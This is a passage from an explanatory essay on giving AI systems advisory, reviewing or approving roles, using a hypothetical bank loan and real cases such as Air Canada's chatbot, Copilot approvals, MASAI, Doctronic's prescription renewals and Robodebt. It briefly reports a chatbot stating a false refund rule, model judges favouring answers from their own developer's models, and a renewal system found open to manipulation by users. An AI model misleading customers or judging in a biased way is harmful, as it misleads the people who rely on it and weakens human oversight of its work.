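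Air Canada hadn't explained this last argument. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took it to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

Moffatt won by proving *negligent misrepresentation*, which has five elements. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer. The chatbot's answer was misleading, and the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer, since a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is more reliable than another. Relying on it caused a loss, because Moffatt wouldn't otherwise have flown at the last minute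 for the full fare. The contract defence failed because Air Canada hadn't supplied the relevant terms. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The chatbot stated a false rule and didn't rank any options, so under the four-function definitions it acted more like an analyst than an advisor. But the false rule made one option, buying now and claiming later, look safe. The bank's chatbot could influence the loan applicant's choice in the same way if it wrongly said that early repayment was free. On the tribunal's reasoning, the bank couldn't defend itself just by pointing to a correct page elsewhere on its site.

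The decision has little authority as precedent because the tribunal's rulings don't bind courts, or even its own members in later cases. Business Law Today considers the case a helpful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools, but acknowledges that it isn't a court decision. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list on the law of obligations, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, but expected many similar cases.

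The tribunal's analysis was thin because Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and the tribunal decided the case on written submissions. Air Canada also provided no information about how the chatbot worked, so the decision doesn't establish whether the chatbot used a language model, or what reasonable care would require of a company that deploys one. The calculation of damages contains two C$10 errors, both in the airline's favour. A better-prepared defendant might produce its contract terms, or show that it had tested the chatbot and put a clear warning beside each answer. A court would then have to decide how much care is enough, a question the tribunal could avoid because Air Canada's defence was weak.

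## The reviewer checks work done by others

A reviewer checks the loan officer's finished repayment calculation against the bank's standard, whereas an advisor gives the officer a recommendation before the decision. The value of the check depends on whether the system finds mistakes the officer would miss and what it is allowed to do when it finds one.

### Comment, hold and certify

The word "review" covers three powers. A reviewer with the power to *comment* can note on the file that a tax refund isn't earnings, but the officer can ignore the note. A reviewer with the power to *hold* can stop the file until somebody deals with the refund. A reviewer with the power to *certify* can declare that the calculation meets the standard, and other people or programs may then rely on that declaration.

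The system's comments don't bind the bank, so commenting is the safest power to give a system whose error rate is still unknown. But comments are useless if the officer never reads them, so the bank could require the officer to answer each one briefly. The system should only point out the mistake. If it adds that the bank ought to lend €12,000 instead, it is giving advice, and its supplier would struggle to claim the EU's exemption for systems that improve completed human work.

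A hold can hurt the applicant even though no money leaves the bank. Somebody who needs €20,000 by Friday to take over a shop lease may lose the shop while the file is on hold. If nobody can lift the hold, it amounts to a refusal. The role definition should therefore set a deadline and name a person who can release the file. The system should also state which rule the file broke, since the officer can't correct an unexplained fault.

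Certifying a loan can amount to approving it. Suppose the bank pays out a loan once it has both the officer's signature and the system's certificate. If the certificate comes last and triggers the payment, the system is an approver, because no person has to act after it. If the officer signs last, the system isn't an approver, but the officer may see the certificate and sign without checking anything. A bank can also make the system an approver by accident, if its software pays out any loan that the system hasn't held within an hour.

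A certificate can cover much less than an approval. It might state only that the arithmetic is right, while an approval means that the bank will lend. A narrower certificate leaves more for the officer to judge.

### Copilot code review

GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, offers reviewers a separate option for each of these powers. A programmer who wants to change a shared program opens a *pull request*, a proposal that colleagues can inspect before anyone merges it into the program. A reviewer can choose "Comment", "Request changes" or "Approve". A team can require a certain number of approvals before a merge.

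GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, could at first only comment. *Using Copilot as a reviewer in GitHub.com*, a training page from GitHub's owner, Microsoft, describes its role as advisory and leaves the final sign-off to human reviewers, but this is now out of date. According to GitHub's announcement *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (1 September 2026), Copilot can submit an approval that counts towards the required number. The feature is in public preview and is off by default. An administrator can turn it on for a whole organisation or a single repository (one project's store of code), and can restrict it to certain files. If a programmer adds new code after Copilot approves, GitHub cancels the approval, as it would a human reviewer's.

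Every Copilot review now also includes an "approval assessment", which shows whether Copilot rates the change as ready. The assessment counts as an approval only if the repository's administrator has enabled that setting. When it does count, Copilot is an approver under the four-function definitions if the team requires only one approval and its software merges the change automatically, but not if a programmer still has to approve or merge the change. A cautious team could let Copilot approve corrections to a manual but not changes to the code that handles payments.

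The announcement does not describe a matching power for Copilot to block a change. If Copilot withholds its approval, a colleague can approve the change instead. This reverses the four-function scheme, in which a reviewer may hold work back but not authorise it. A bank would have good reason to prefer the scheme, because a mistaken hold causes some delay, while a mistaken certificate can lose the bank the whole €20,000. The announcement also gives no figures on how often Copilot approves faulty code, so a company would have to measure this itself before letting the approvals count.

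GitHub's rules reflect the principle that authors shouldn't approve their own work. Copilot also has an agent that writes code, and under GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the person who asked the agent for a change can't supply a required approval for it, so another reviewer must. But since late August 2026, Copilot code review can automatically review pull requests from bots, including that agent (GitHub, 2026). The announcement of the approval feature contains no exception for code the agent wrote. If a team let Copilot's approvals count, the same product could both write and certify the team's code.

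### Why independence matters most

A reviewer can be careful and well informed and still add little, if it tends to make the same mistakes as the author. Let e be the share of files that contain an error, and m the share of those errors that the reviewer misses. The share of files that remain wrong after review is

e × m

If 10% of files contain an error and the reviewer misses 20% of these, 2% of files remain wrong (0.10 × 0.20). If shared blind spots raise the miss rate to 60%, 6% remain wrong. The next table applies these rates to 1,000 loan files and assumes that the reviewer also holds 5% of the correct files by mistake.

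| Result for 1,000 files, 100 of them wrong | Reviewer misses 20% | Reviewer misses 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong files held | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong files let through | 20 | 60 |
| Correct files held by mistake | 45 | 45 |
| Share of all holds that are mistaken | 36% | 53% |

The bank may easily overlook the difference because it sees only the errors the reviewer catches. With the weaker reviewer, it would see 40 errors per 1,000 files instead of 80, so the officers' work would look better. Officers would also find that more than half of the weaker reviewer's holds were false alarms, and might start to release held files without checking them.

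Adding a second reviewer doesn't necessarily help. If it also misses 20% of errors, independently of the first, only 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.4% of files remain wrong. If it misses exactly the same errors as the first, 2% remain wrong, the same as with one reviewer.

A review can fail when two copies of one model make the same error, even if a human is officially the author. Suppose the officer calculates the repayments from income figures that the bank's AI analyst extracted, and a copy of the same model reviews the calculation. If both copies misread a figure in the same way, the file will pass. Two models from different suppliers may also share a weakness, because developers train their models on much of the same text. If a kind of tax form is rare in that text, both models may read it badly.

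Seeing the author's conclusion can also bias a reviewer. One that knows the loan officer calculated an income of €34,000 may look for figures that add up to that amount. The bank can prevent this by having the reviewer work out the income from the documents without seeing the officer's figure, then having ordinary software compare the two results. A reviewer of computer code or a scientific paper has to see the author's conclusion in order to judge it, but it can work without seeing what other reviewers thought.

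### How often language models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had each answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they agreed about 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

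When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they shared a developer or a basic architecture. On the larger leaderboard, each similarity raised agreement by about 7 or 8 percentage points. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A bank that buys its reviewer from a second supplier therefore gets some independence, but perhaps less than it expects.

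Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models also had more similar errors, even after accounting for developer and architecture. They report that Goel and colleagues reached the same conclusion in concurrent work with a different measure. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a second model may be less likely to catch those that remain.

The 60% isn't itself a miss rate. A reviewer that works out its own answer and compares it with the author's will miss an error only if it is also wrong and also gives the same wrong answer. The miss rate is therefore

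m = P(reviewer wrong, given author wrong) × P(same answer, given both wrong)

Suppose the reviewer is also wrong in half of the cases the author gets wrong. If the two give the same wrong answer in a third of these cases, the reviewer misses 0.5 × 0.33 = 17% of the author's errors. If they give the same wrong answer in 60%, it misses 30%. When their wrong answers differ, comparing them still shows that there is an error, and a person can look at the file. This is a good reason to have the reviewer calculate an income figure itself instead of asking it whether the officer's figure seems right.

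Kim and colleagues also tested how models judge other models' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. This overrating was often larger for models from the judge's own developer. Judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked right answers wrong when they didn't know the answer themselves. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring these distortions for each pair of models against answers known to be correct. The bank could do this by having an officer rework a random sample of files that the reviewer had passed.

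These results come from exam questions and from models available by mid-2025, so the percentages may not apply to current models reading tax returns. Wrong answer keys may also account for some of the agreement. If the official answer is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will count as making the same error, and this would affect accurate models most. In a third test, which didn't use multiple-choice questions, twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Their differences from human ratings were again correlated, although Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are subjective.

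Giving the reviewer different instructions probably isn't enough to make it independent. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wu and colleagues in which a model's answers remained similar even after changes to the prompt and to the randomness of the output. That study was about variety rather than errors, and specific instructions can help a model find particular kinds of mistake. But telling a copy of the loan model to act as "a strict auditor" doesn't give it new knowledge of tax forms.

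If one bank wrongly refuses an applicant, the applicant can try another. Shared errors can weaken this outside check too. Using the résumé ratings, Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers' choices had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of those excluded may have been poor candidates, so the gap may not be due to error alone.

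### The AI reviews at AAAI-26

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received more than 30,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that the organisers added an AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review. The AI system could comment on a paper but not score it or recommend accepting or rejecting it, and it replaced no human reviewer. Each paper had at least two human reviews in the first phase, and the organisers clearly labelled the AI review. Senior committee members could consider it when deciding which papers went on to the second phase.

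The system read each paper in five stages, looking for faults in its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. An automated check looked for problems in the final review, such as revealing the authors' identity, and a person inspected the critical cases. The whole run took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered as a sponsor. The system worked from the paper itself, so the human reviews couldn't influence it.

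The organisers then asked authors and committee members to rate the reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored higher than human ones on six of nine criteria, and their largest lead, 0.67 points, was for identifying technical errors. They scored worse for exaggerating minor issues, making technical errors of their own and giving unhelpful suggestions. Authors were more enthusiastic about the AI reviews than committee members were.

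Committee members' answers suggest that the AI and the humans missed different problems. Members agreed in 46.6% of responses that the AI had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and in 49.4% that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. This difference is desirable in an independent reviewer. But members agreed in only 13.8% of responses that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and disagreed in 55.6%. Many of the extra concerns may have been too minor to matter, or members may have been unwilling to change their minds.

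The survey was voluntary and measured opinions, not whether the reviews were right. Biswas and colleagues also inserted errors into published papers, and the system caught significantly more of them than a model given a simple request for a review. Neither result establishes that the conference chose better papers. Every paper in full review had an AI review, so there was no comparison group without one.

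### The MASAI trial of breast screening

The best evidence on outcomes comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each *mammogram*, an X-ray image of the breast. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the system gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The system also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

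The system's marks were comments for the radiologist to consider. A low score had more effect because it meant that one reader was enough. But a radiologist still read every examination, so the system could not clear a woman or recall her for further tests by itself.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. *Augmentation or erosion?* also gives the earlier results on detection and workload.

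| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44.2% lower | – |

*Interval cancers* are cancers diagnosed after a screening found nothing, either before the next screening or within two years of the last. They matter because a screening programme could find more harmless tumours while missing just as many dangerous ones. The trial tested whether AI support was *non-inferior*, meaning that its interval cancer rate was at most 20% higher than that of double reading. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI support narrowly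 passed.

Lund University's announcement is headlined "Fewer missed cancer cases". There were fewer interval cancers, 82 against 93, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The evidence that detection improved is much stronger. It still doesn't prove that the AI saved lives, because the researchers measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor *overdiagnosis*, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

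The trial also tested the marks and the risk scores together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. If the overall result holds for the examinations the system scored as lower risk, one human reader with the system did at least as well on them as two without it, which is encouraging for a bank. But Swedish hospitals could check the system against cancers that appeared within two years, and the bank has no such check on its refusals.

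ScreenTrustCAD, another breast screening study, let its AI system hold examinations for further review. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the design, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's risk score passed a set limit, the examination went to a conference of radiologists even when neither reader had flagged it. Dembrower and colleagues, who ran the study, found this better than conventional reading. The AI couldn't prevent a further review, and the radiologists' first judgments stayed independent of it. The drawback is that this design adds a reader, while MASAI's saved reading time.

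### Whether the human still searches for errors

After the loan system lists the problems it found in a file, an officer usually looks at the file too. The officer may search the whole file or only check whether each listed item is right. An officer who only checks the list can't find problems the system missed, even though the bank nominally has two reviewers.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The absence of a prompt seems to have reassured them. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included far more AI errors than a clinic would see, so it can't show how large the effect is in daily work.

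Another eye-tracking study had more favourable results. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports that with AI support, the radiologists distinguished cancer from healthy tissue more accurately and spent more time on the areas that contained real lesions. Their average sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not clearly change. This is compatible with the British finding, because directing attention to marked areas helps when the marks are right but does harm when they are missing.

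The loan case illustrates how both effects combine. Suppose 100 files contain an error and the system flags 80 of them. An officer who finds 71% of errors without help would catch 71, including about 14 of the 20 that the system missed. With the system's list, the officer might confirm 76 of the 80 flagged errors but find only 39% of the other 20, or about 8, for a total of 84. The list improves the result even though the officer searches less well, but the total would have been 90 if the officer had kept searching as before. A good overall result, like MASAI's, can therefore hide a loss of human vigilance. The 71% and 39% come from the British readers, and the other numbers are invented.

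The bank can protect the officer's search by having the officer record any errors in the file before the system's list appears. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a study of chest X-rays, contrasts two times for showing the findings of computer-aided detection (CAD) software. If the findings appear only after the radiologist's own reading, the radiologist has the chance to make a full systematic search first. If they appear from the start, they may change how the radiologist searches. Searching the file first takes the officer more time than working through a list, so the bank might require it only for larger loans and a random sample of smaller ones.

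The bank should also count the errors that officers find outside the system's list. If that number drops to zero, the system may have become very good or the officers may have stopped looking. To find out which, it needs somebody to check a sample of the same files without seeing the list.

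## The approver makes a decision take effect

Approving something changes somebody's rights, money or status. When the bank grants the loan, the applicant gains a right to €20,000 and a duty to repay it. A doctor who renews a prescription entitles the patient to collect a medicine, and an official who registers a business name gives the business a new legal status. If an AI approver does any of these things by mistake, the decision may bind the institution before anyone notices.

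### Whether a decision needs a human mind

It isn't obvious that an institution has decided an application that nobody has thought about. Three judges of the Federal Court of Australia disagreed about this in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), in which a tax officer generated a letter from a computer template and didn't read it before it went out.

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest for late payment. In November 2014 his accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest. The officer in charge meant to agree on a date for paying the tax and consider the interest later. He entered some details into a letter template, which produced an offer to accept A$839,115.43, described as including interest, by 30 January 2015. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The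 Taxation Office later called the letter a mistake, and in May 2016 it cancelled only a very small part of the interest.

Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to cancel the interest and couldn't use it again. Two of the three judges rejected this. They accepted that the letter, read naturally, offered to clear the whole debt, but held that a decision generally requires both a conclusion that somebody reaches by a mental process and an outward act that makes it final. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, so he had made no decision about it. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018, as Campbell (2018) reports in *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*.

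Justice Kerr, who dissented, would have asked whether the officer was following the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would regard the result as a decision. He pointed out that government departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk. Some statutes, such as the Business Names Registration Act 2011, treat a computer's decision as the agency's own. The majority thought a letter would rarely again differ so much from what its sender intended, but Kerr doubted it.

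Kerr's test suits AI approvers better. Under the majority's test, nobody can tell from a letter alone whether it contains a decision, because that depends on what an official was thinking. An agency could therefore refuse to honor mistakes its system makes in a person's favor. However, the ruling doesn't make every automated decision void. The majority accepted that their general rule might not fit every issue, and the template was a tool for writing letters rather than a system meant to make decisions.

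Parliament can also authorise decisions made without a human mind. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, a 2026 bill on Australia's disability insurance scheme would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion and forming "a state of mind". Weisenberger (2026) reports in *Robodebt encore?* that the bill passed a vote in August 2026.

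The bank's position is simpler because a loan is a contract, and courts usually ask what a reasonable person would understand from an offer, not what the lender privately intended. Pintarich also raised a contract argument, but only on appeal, and the court refused to consider it.

### What an approver needs beyond an advisor

Unlike an advisor, an approver needs authority, granted either by statute or by someone entitled to delegate it. The bank's board would have to state in writing that loans the system grants are the bank's loans, and name the manager who answers for them. A login that lets payments through does not give the system this authority.

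An approver's reasons must also make sense to the applicant, who hasn't seen the file and doesn't know the lending policy. If the reason given were "Your income fell by 21% and our limit is 20%", the applicant could reply that the fall came from ten weeks in hospital. People also need to know that software made the decision. Australia's information commissioner examined 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*.

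The record should let the bank reconstruct the decision later, so it should include the documents, the extracted figures, the rule and the software version. Pintarich's tax officer couldn't explain how the sentence about interest had got into the letter. He testified that the office had hundreds of template letters, and nobody gave evidence of which ones he had chosen.

An appeal must go to someone who can replace the decision. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) describes an Australian procedure in which a reviewer can only order another assessment, and the system then decides again. If the facts and the rule haven't changed, the applicant will probably get the same answer.

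Some decisions are easier to reverse than others. The bank can reopen an application it wrongly refused, though the applicant may have lost a shop lease in the meantime. A wrongly approved loan is harder to undo once the applicant has spent the money. The bank could make each contract binding only after a day, so that an officer has time to withdraw a faulty approval.

### Why a cap on single loans isn't enough

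Suppose the bank lets its system grant loans of up to €20,000. One evening the system starts to misread a new tax form and takes applicants' turnover for their income. It grants 15 loans an hour from 5 p.m. until the officers return at 9 a.m., which makes 240 loans worth up to €4.8 million. Every loan is within the cap. In general, the most the bank can lend before anybody notices a fault is

exposure = c × r × h

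where c is the cap on a single loan, r is the number of loans per hour and h is the number of hours until somebody notices. The cap limits only c. If the bank adds a limit T on the total, the exposure becomes

exposure = min(c × r × h, T)

With a nightly limit of €200,000, the system stops approving loans after ten of the maximum size. It should then pass further applications to an officer instead of refusing them.

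The total matters more for software than for a group of loan officers, because a software fault can affect every case at once. If each of the 240 loans independently has a 2% chance of being bad, the bank can expect about five bad loans a night and set its interest rates accordingly. If instead there is a 2% chance each night that one fault makes all 240 bad, the average is the same, but the bank will have no bad loans on most nights and 240 on a few.

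The bank also has to decide what to count towards each limit. Three agents that each have their own €200,000 limit can lend €600,000 between them, so they need a shared limit. Each applicant needs a limit too, or one person could take out three loans of €20,000 in a night. A nightly limit doesn't stop a fault that continues for weeks, since €200,000 a night adds up to €6 million in a month. A limit on the total value of loans from batches that no officer has sampled would force the bank to check the system's work before lending more.

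Even a limit on single cases works only if the software enforces it. The officer in Pintarich's case wrongly believed that he needed a senior colleague's approval to cancel more than A$75,000 in interest. His letter offered to accept about A$318,000 less than the account showed. A simple software check comparing that reduction with A$75,000 would have stopped the letter.

### Authority to grant but not to refuse

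An institution can give a system *one-sided authority*, which lets it decide in one direction only. The bank's system might approve clear cases by itself and pass the rest to an officer, because only the officer can refuse a case.

The usual argument for this is that the two kinds of error do unequal harm. A wrongful refusal mainly hurts the applicant. If the bank wrongly grants a loan, much of the loss falls on the bank, which chose to use the system and can absorb a few bad loans. A refused applicant also has a greater need for a person who can explain the decision and change it.

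California applied similar reasoning to health insurance in SB 1120, a law in force since January 2025. It covers *utilization review*, an insurer's check that treatment is medically necessary. DLA Piper (2024) reports that software may not deny, delay or modify care based even in part on medical necessity, and that decisions must rest on the patient's own records. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, argued that an algorithm can't fully understand a patient's history and that its misuse can have devastating consequences (The Almanac, *Becker bill targets use of AI in denying health claims*, 2024).

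SB 1120 reserves determinations of medical necessity for licensed health professionals, and granting care can involve such a determination. So the law might not give software one-sided authority to grant care but not deny it, even though its ban doesn't mention granting care. An insurer would take less legal risk if its software granted only treatments that need no medical judgment under the insurer's own rules.

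Other states have followed. Texas passed a law in 2025 that bars automated systems from making adverse determinations, wholly or partly. Arizona passed a law the same year, in force since July 2026, that requires a medical director to individually review each denial made on grounds of medical necessity. None of these laws can by itself ensure that a doctor who signs denials in bulk has really considered them.

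Wrongly granting a request also harms people. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the US public insurance programme for older people, estimates in its *WISeR Model RFA* that wasteful care accounts for about 25% of health spending. Taxpayers bear much of that cost, and a patient who has a useless operation faces its risks without benefit. A borrower who can't repay a loan may lose more than an applicant who was refused one.

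CMS is trying to prevent such grants through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. The model covers services such as skin substitutes, nerve stimulator implants and keyhole surgery for knee arthritis, according to Reed Smith's *CMS launches WISeR Model to target waste*. Technology companies use AI to help review requests, either before treatment or before Medicare pays. When CMS announced the model, it promised that licensed clinicians, not machines, would make the final decision to deny coverage.

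The companies have a financial reason to recommend denials because they receive a share of the savings, as the National Law Review's *New WISeR Model Aims to Leverage AI Technology to Reduce Costs* (2025) explains. House Democrats introduced a bill to repeal the model, but the model started in six states on 1 January 2026 and is due to run until the end of 2031. Texas and Arizona can be among the six because their insurance laws don't govern the federal programme.

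One-sided authority can still be justified despite this objection, but an institution has to work out which error does more harm in each kind of case. It also needs to look harder for wrongful grants. A refused applicant will often complain, whereas somebody who gets an unaffordable loan has no reason to until they can't make the repayments. If nobody checks a sample of the grants, the bank may take the lack of complaints as evidence that its decisions were correct.

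One-sided authority can also affect the cases that the system doesn't grant. Those applicants wait longer, so a ban on automated delay matters as well as a ban on denial. Officers may come to treat the system's failure to grant a loan as advice to refuse it. The bank could reduce this effect by also sending officers some files that the system would have granted, without telling them which ones.

### Utah's AI prescription renewals

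Wrongly granting a prescription can be more dangerous than wrongly refusing one. Utah is testing an AI system from Doctronic that may renew a patient's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year.

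The agreement supplies part of the legal power an approver needs. Utah's licensing division promises not to punish Doctronic for practising without a licence, as long as the company keeps to the terms. It also promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relies on the system. The state can't waive federal law, but the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

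The system may not start or change a treatment, or renew controlled substances, which are drugs the law restricts because people may abuse them. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, adds that the pilot excludes injectables and drugs for pain management and attention deficit disorder. "Pain management" must have a narrow meaning here, because the agreement's list of 192 permitted entries includes ibuprofen. The list also includes blood thinners and a drug for irregular heartbeat, so a wrong renewal could do harm even when the risk of abuse is low.

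A patient first proves their identity and photographs the medicine's label. The system checks a national prescription network for a more recent prescription. It asks the patient whether the medicine is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it can send the renewal to a pharmacy. It sends the request to a doctor if the information conflicts, the case is complex or something seems unsafe. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI system produced the renewal and can also refer it to a doctor.

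Doctors check less as the pilot goes on, and this changes the system's function.

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' check | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | Advisor |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | Approver |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards | Approver |

Becker's Hospital Review reports a stricter version of the first phase, with 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no score the system must reach before the checks loosen. But the state can end the agreement at any time.

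About three months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits yet. Outside testers had found that the system might be vulnerable to deliberate manipulation by users, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

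TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results after five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the remaining 9%. They judged 31% of the escalations too cautious.

At these rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommended renewals, and doctors would want more information for about 65 of them. Not all 65 would be harmful, but in the second phase all of them would reach the pharmacy before a doctor looked at them. The 91% may be too high, because the doctors relied on information the system had gathered and may have missed problems it hadn't asked about. The figure is still more relevant than Doctronic's claim of 99.2% agreement on treatment plans, which comes from a study of urgent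 care rather than renewals.

In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members in April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and argued that a renewal requires a fresh clinical judgment. The next day, the state pointed out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation. That answers the objection to the first phase, but the board's argument is stronger for the later phases.

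### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme involved no advanced AI. Between 2015 and 2019, a government computer system compared what people on benefits had reported earning with their income in tax records, and demanded repayment from those it calculated had received too much. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave a total for a longer period. If the system had no better information, it spread this total evenly. For a full year, it used

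average fortnightly income = annual income / 26

Averaging annual income across fortnights gives the right answer only if the person earned the same amount every fortnight. Suppose somebody has no work for 13 fortnights, correctly reports no income and receives benefits. They then find a job, leave benefits and earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the rest of the year. Their annual income is A$26,000, so the average is A$1,000 a fortnight. This makes it look as if they hid A$13,000 while on benefits, although they reported everything.

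Before the scheme, officials usually investigated such a mismatch, for example by asking the employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, the government largely left it to recipients to disprove the figure, sometimes with payslips that were years old. If they didn't respond, the system could treat the average as fact.

The scheme wrongly assessed at least 450,000 people as owing money, according to Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), a page on the independent MP's website. In a 2021 class action ruling, the Federal Court put the number at about 433,000 and the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion. Because the mistake about fortnightly income was built into software, it affected people across the country rather than only those whose files a single official handled.

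In 2023, a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, found that using averages in this way didn't comply with social security law, and called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Officials had received legal advice in 2014, before the scheme began, that it would need a change in the law. Robodebt therefore lacked legal authority as well as adequate human checks. An official who confirmed each calculation without asking for payslips would have fixed neither problem.

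The Commission made 57 recommendations, including a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them (iTnews, *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). The government is still developing the framework. Chaney introduced her own bill in September 2026, which would generally bar agencies from automating discretionary judgments, according to a machine-written summary on OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The government is unlikely to support the bill.

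A newer Australian system has repeated part of the problem. Since November 2025, human assessors have had to enter information about older people into a tool that determines each person's level of care funding. iTnews reports that the assessors can't override the result, even when somebody's health has worsened and the tool assigns them less support. An assessor therefore takes part in every case, but only before the tool decides. By July 2026, the health department had received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate has passed a bill to restore the assessors' judgment, but as of July the lower house had not passed it.

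### When AI approval is justified

The first argument for letting a system approve requests is that waiting can harm people. A careful answer on Monday doesn't help an applicant who needs €20,000 by Friday. Doctronic's proposal to Utah reports that all but five of the state's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county, and a patient who can't reach a doctor may run out of medicine. The company also claims that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, its system's questions could be a stricter check than current practice, though Doctronic has a financial interest in the claim because it charges $4 per renewal.

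Speed is worth having only if somebody can notice errors before the system repeats them many times. People notice a failed password reset within minutes, which helps explain why Dayos put such requests in its lowest tier. A bad loan may go unnoticed for a year, so the bank can't wait for missed repayments to reveal errors. It needs officers to reassess a sample of the system's approved loans each week, and a limit that stops new lending if they fall behind.

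Software can also treat like cases alike. Two loan officers may disagree about the same file, or one may grow stricter towards the end of the day. A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, but a language model can give different answers to the same question. The bank could therefore have the model extract the income and let a fixed rule approve the loan. The rule would still have to be sound, since Robodebt consistently applied an unsound one.

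A good log would also give the bank a fuller record than most officers keep. If a rule made the decision, the log can show exactly which figure met which limit. But if a language model weighed the whole file, the log would record the model's explanation, which might not reflect how it reached the answer.

A €1,000 loan to a salaried person who has been a customer for ten years could meet these conditions. The bank can state the rule in advance, test it on thousands of past loans and afford the mistakes, as long as it limits their total. The self-employed applicant's €20,000 loan doesn't meet them, because somebody has to judge whether ten weeks in hospital explain the fall in income, and the bank has no rule for that.

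## When a recommendation counts as the decision

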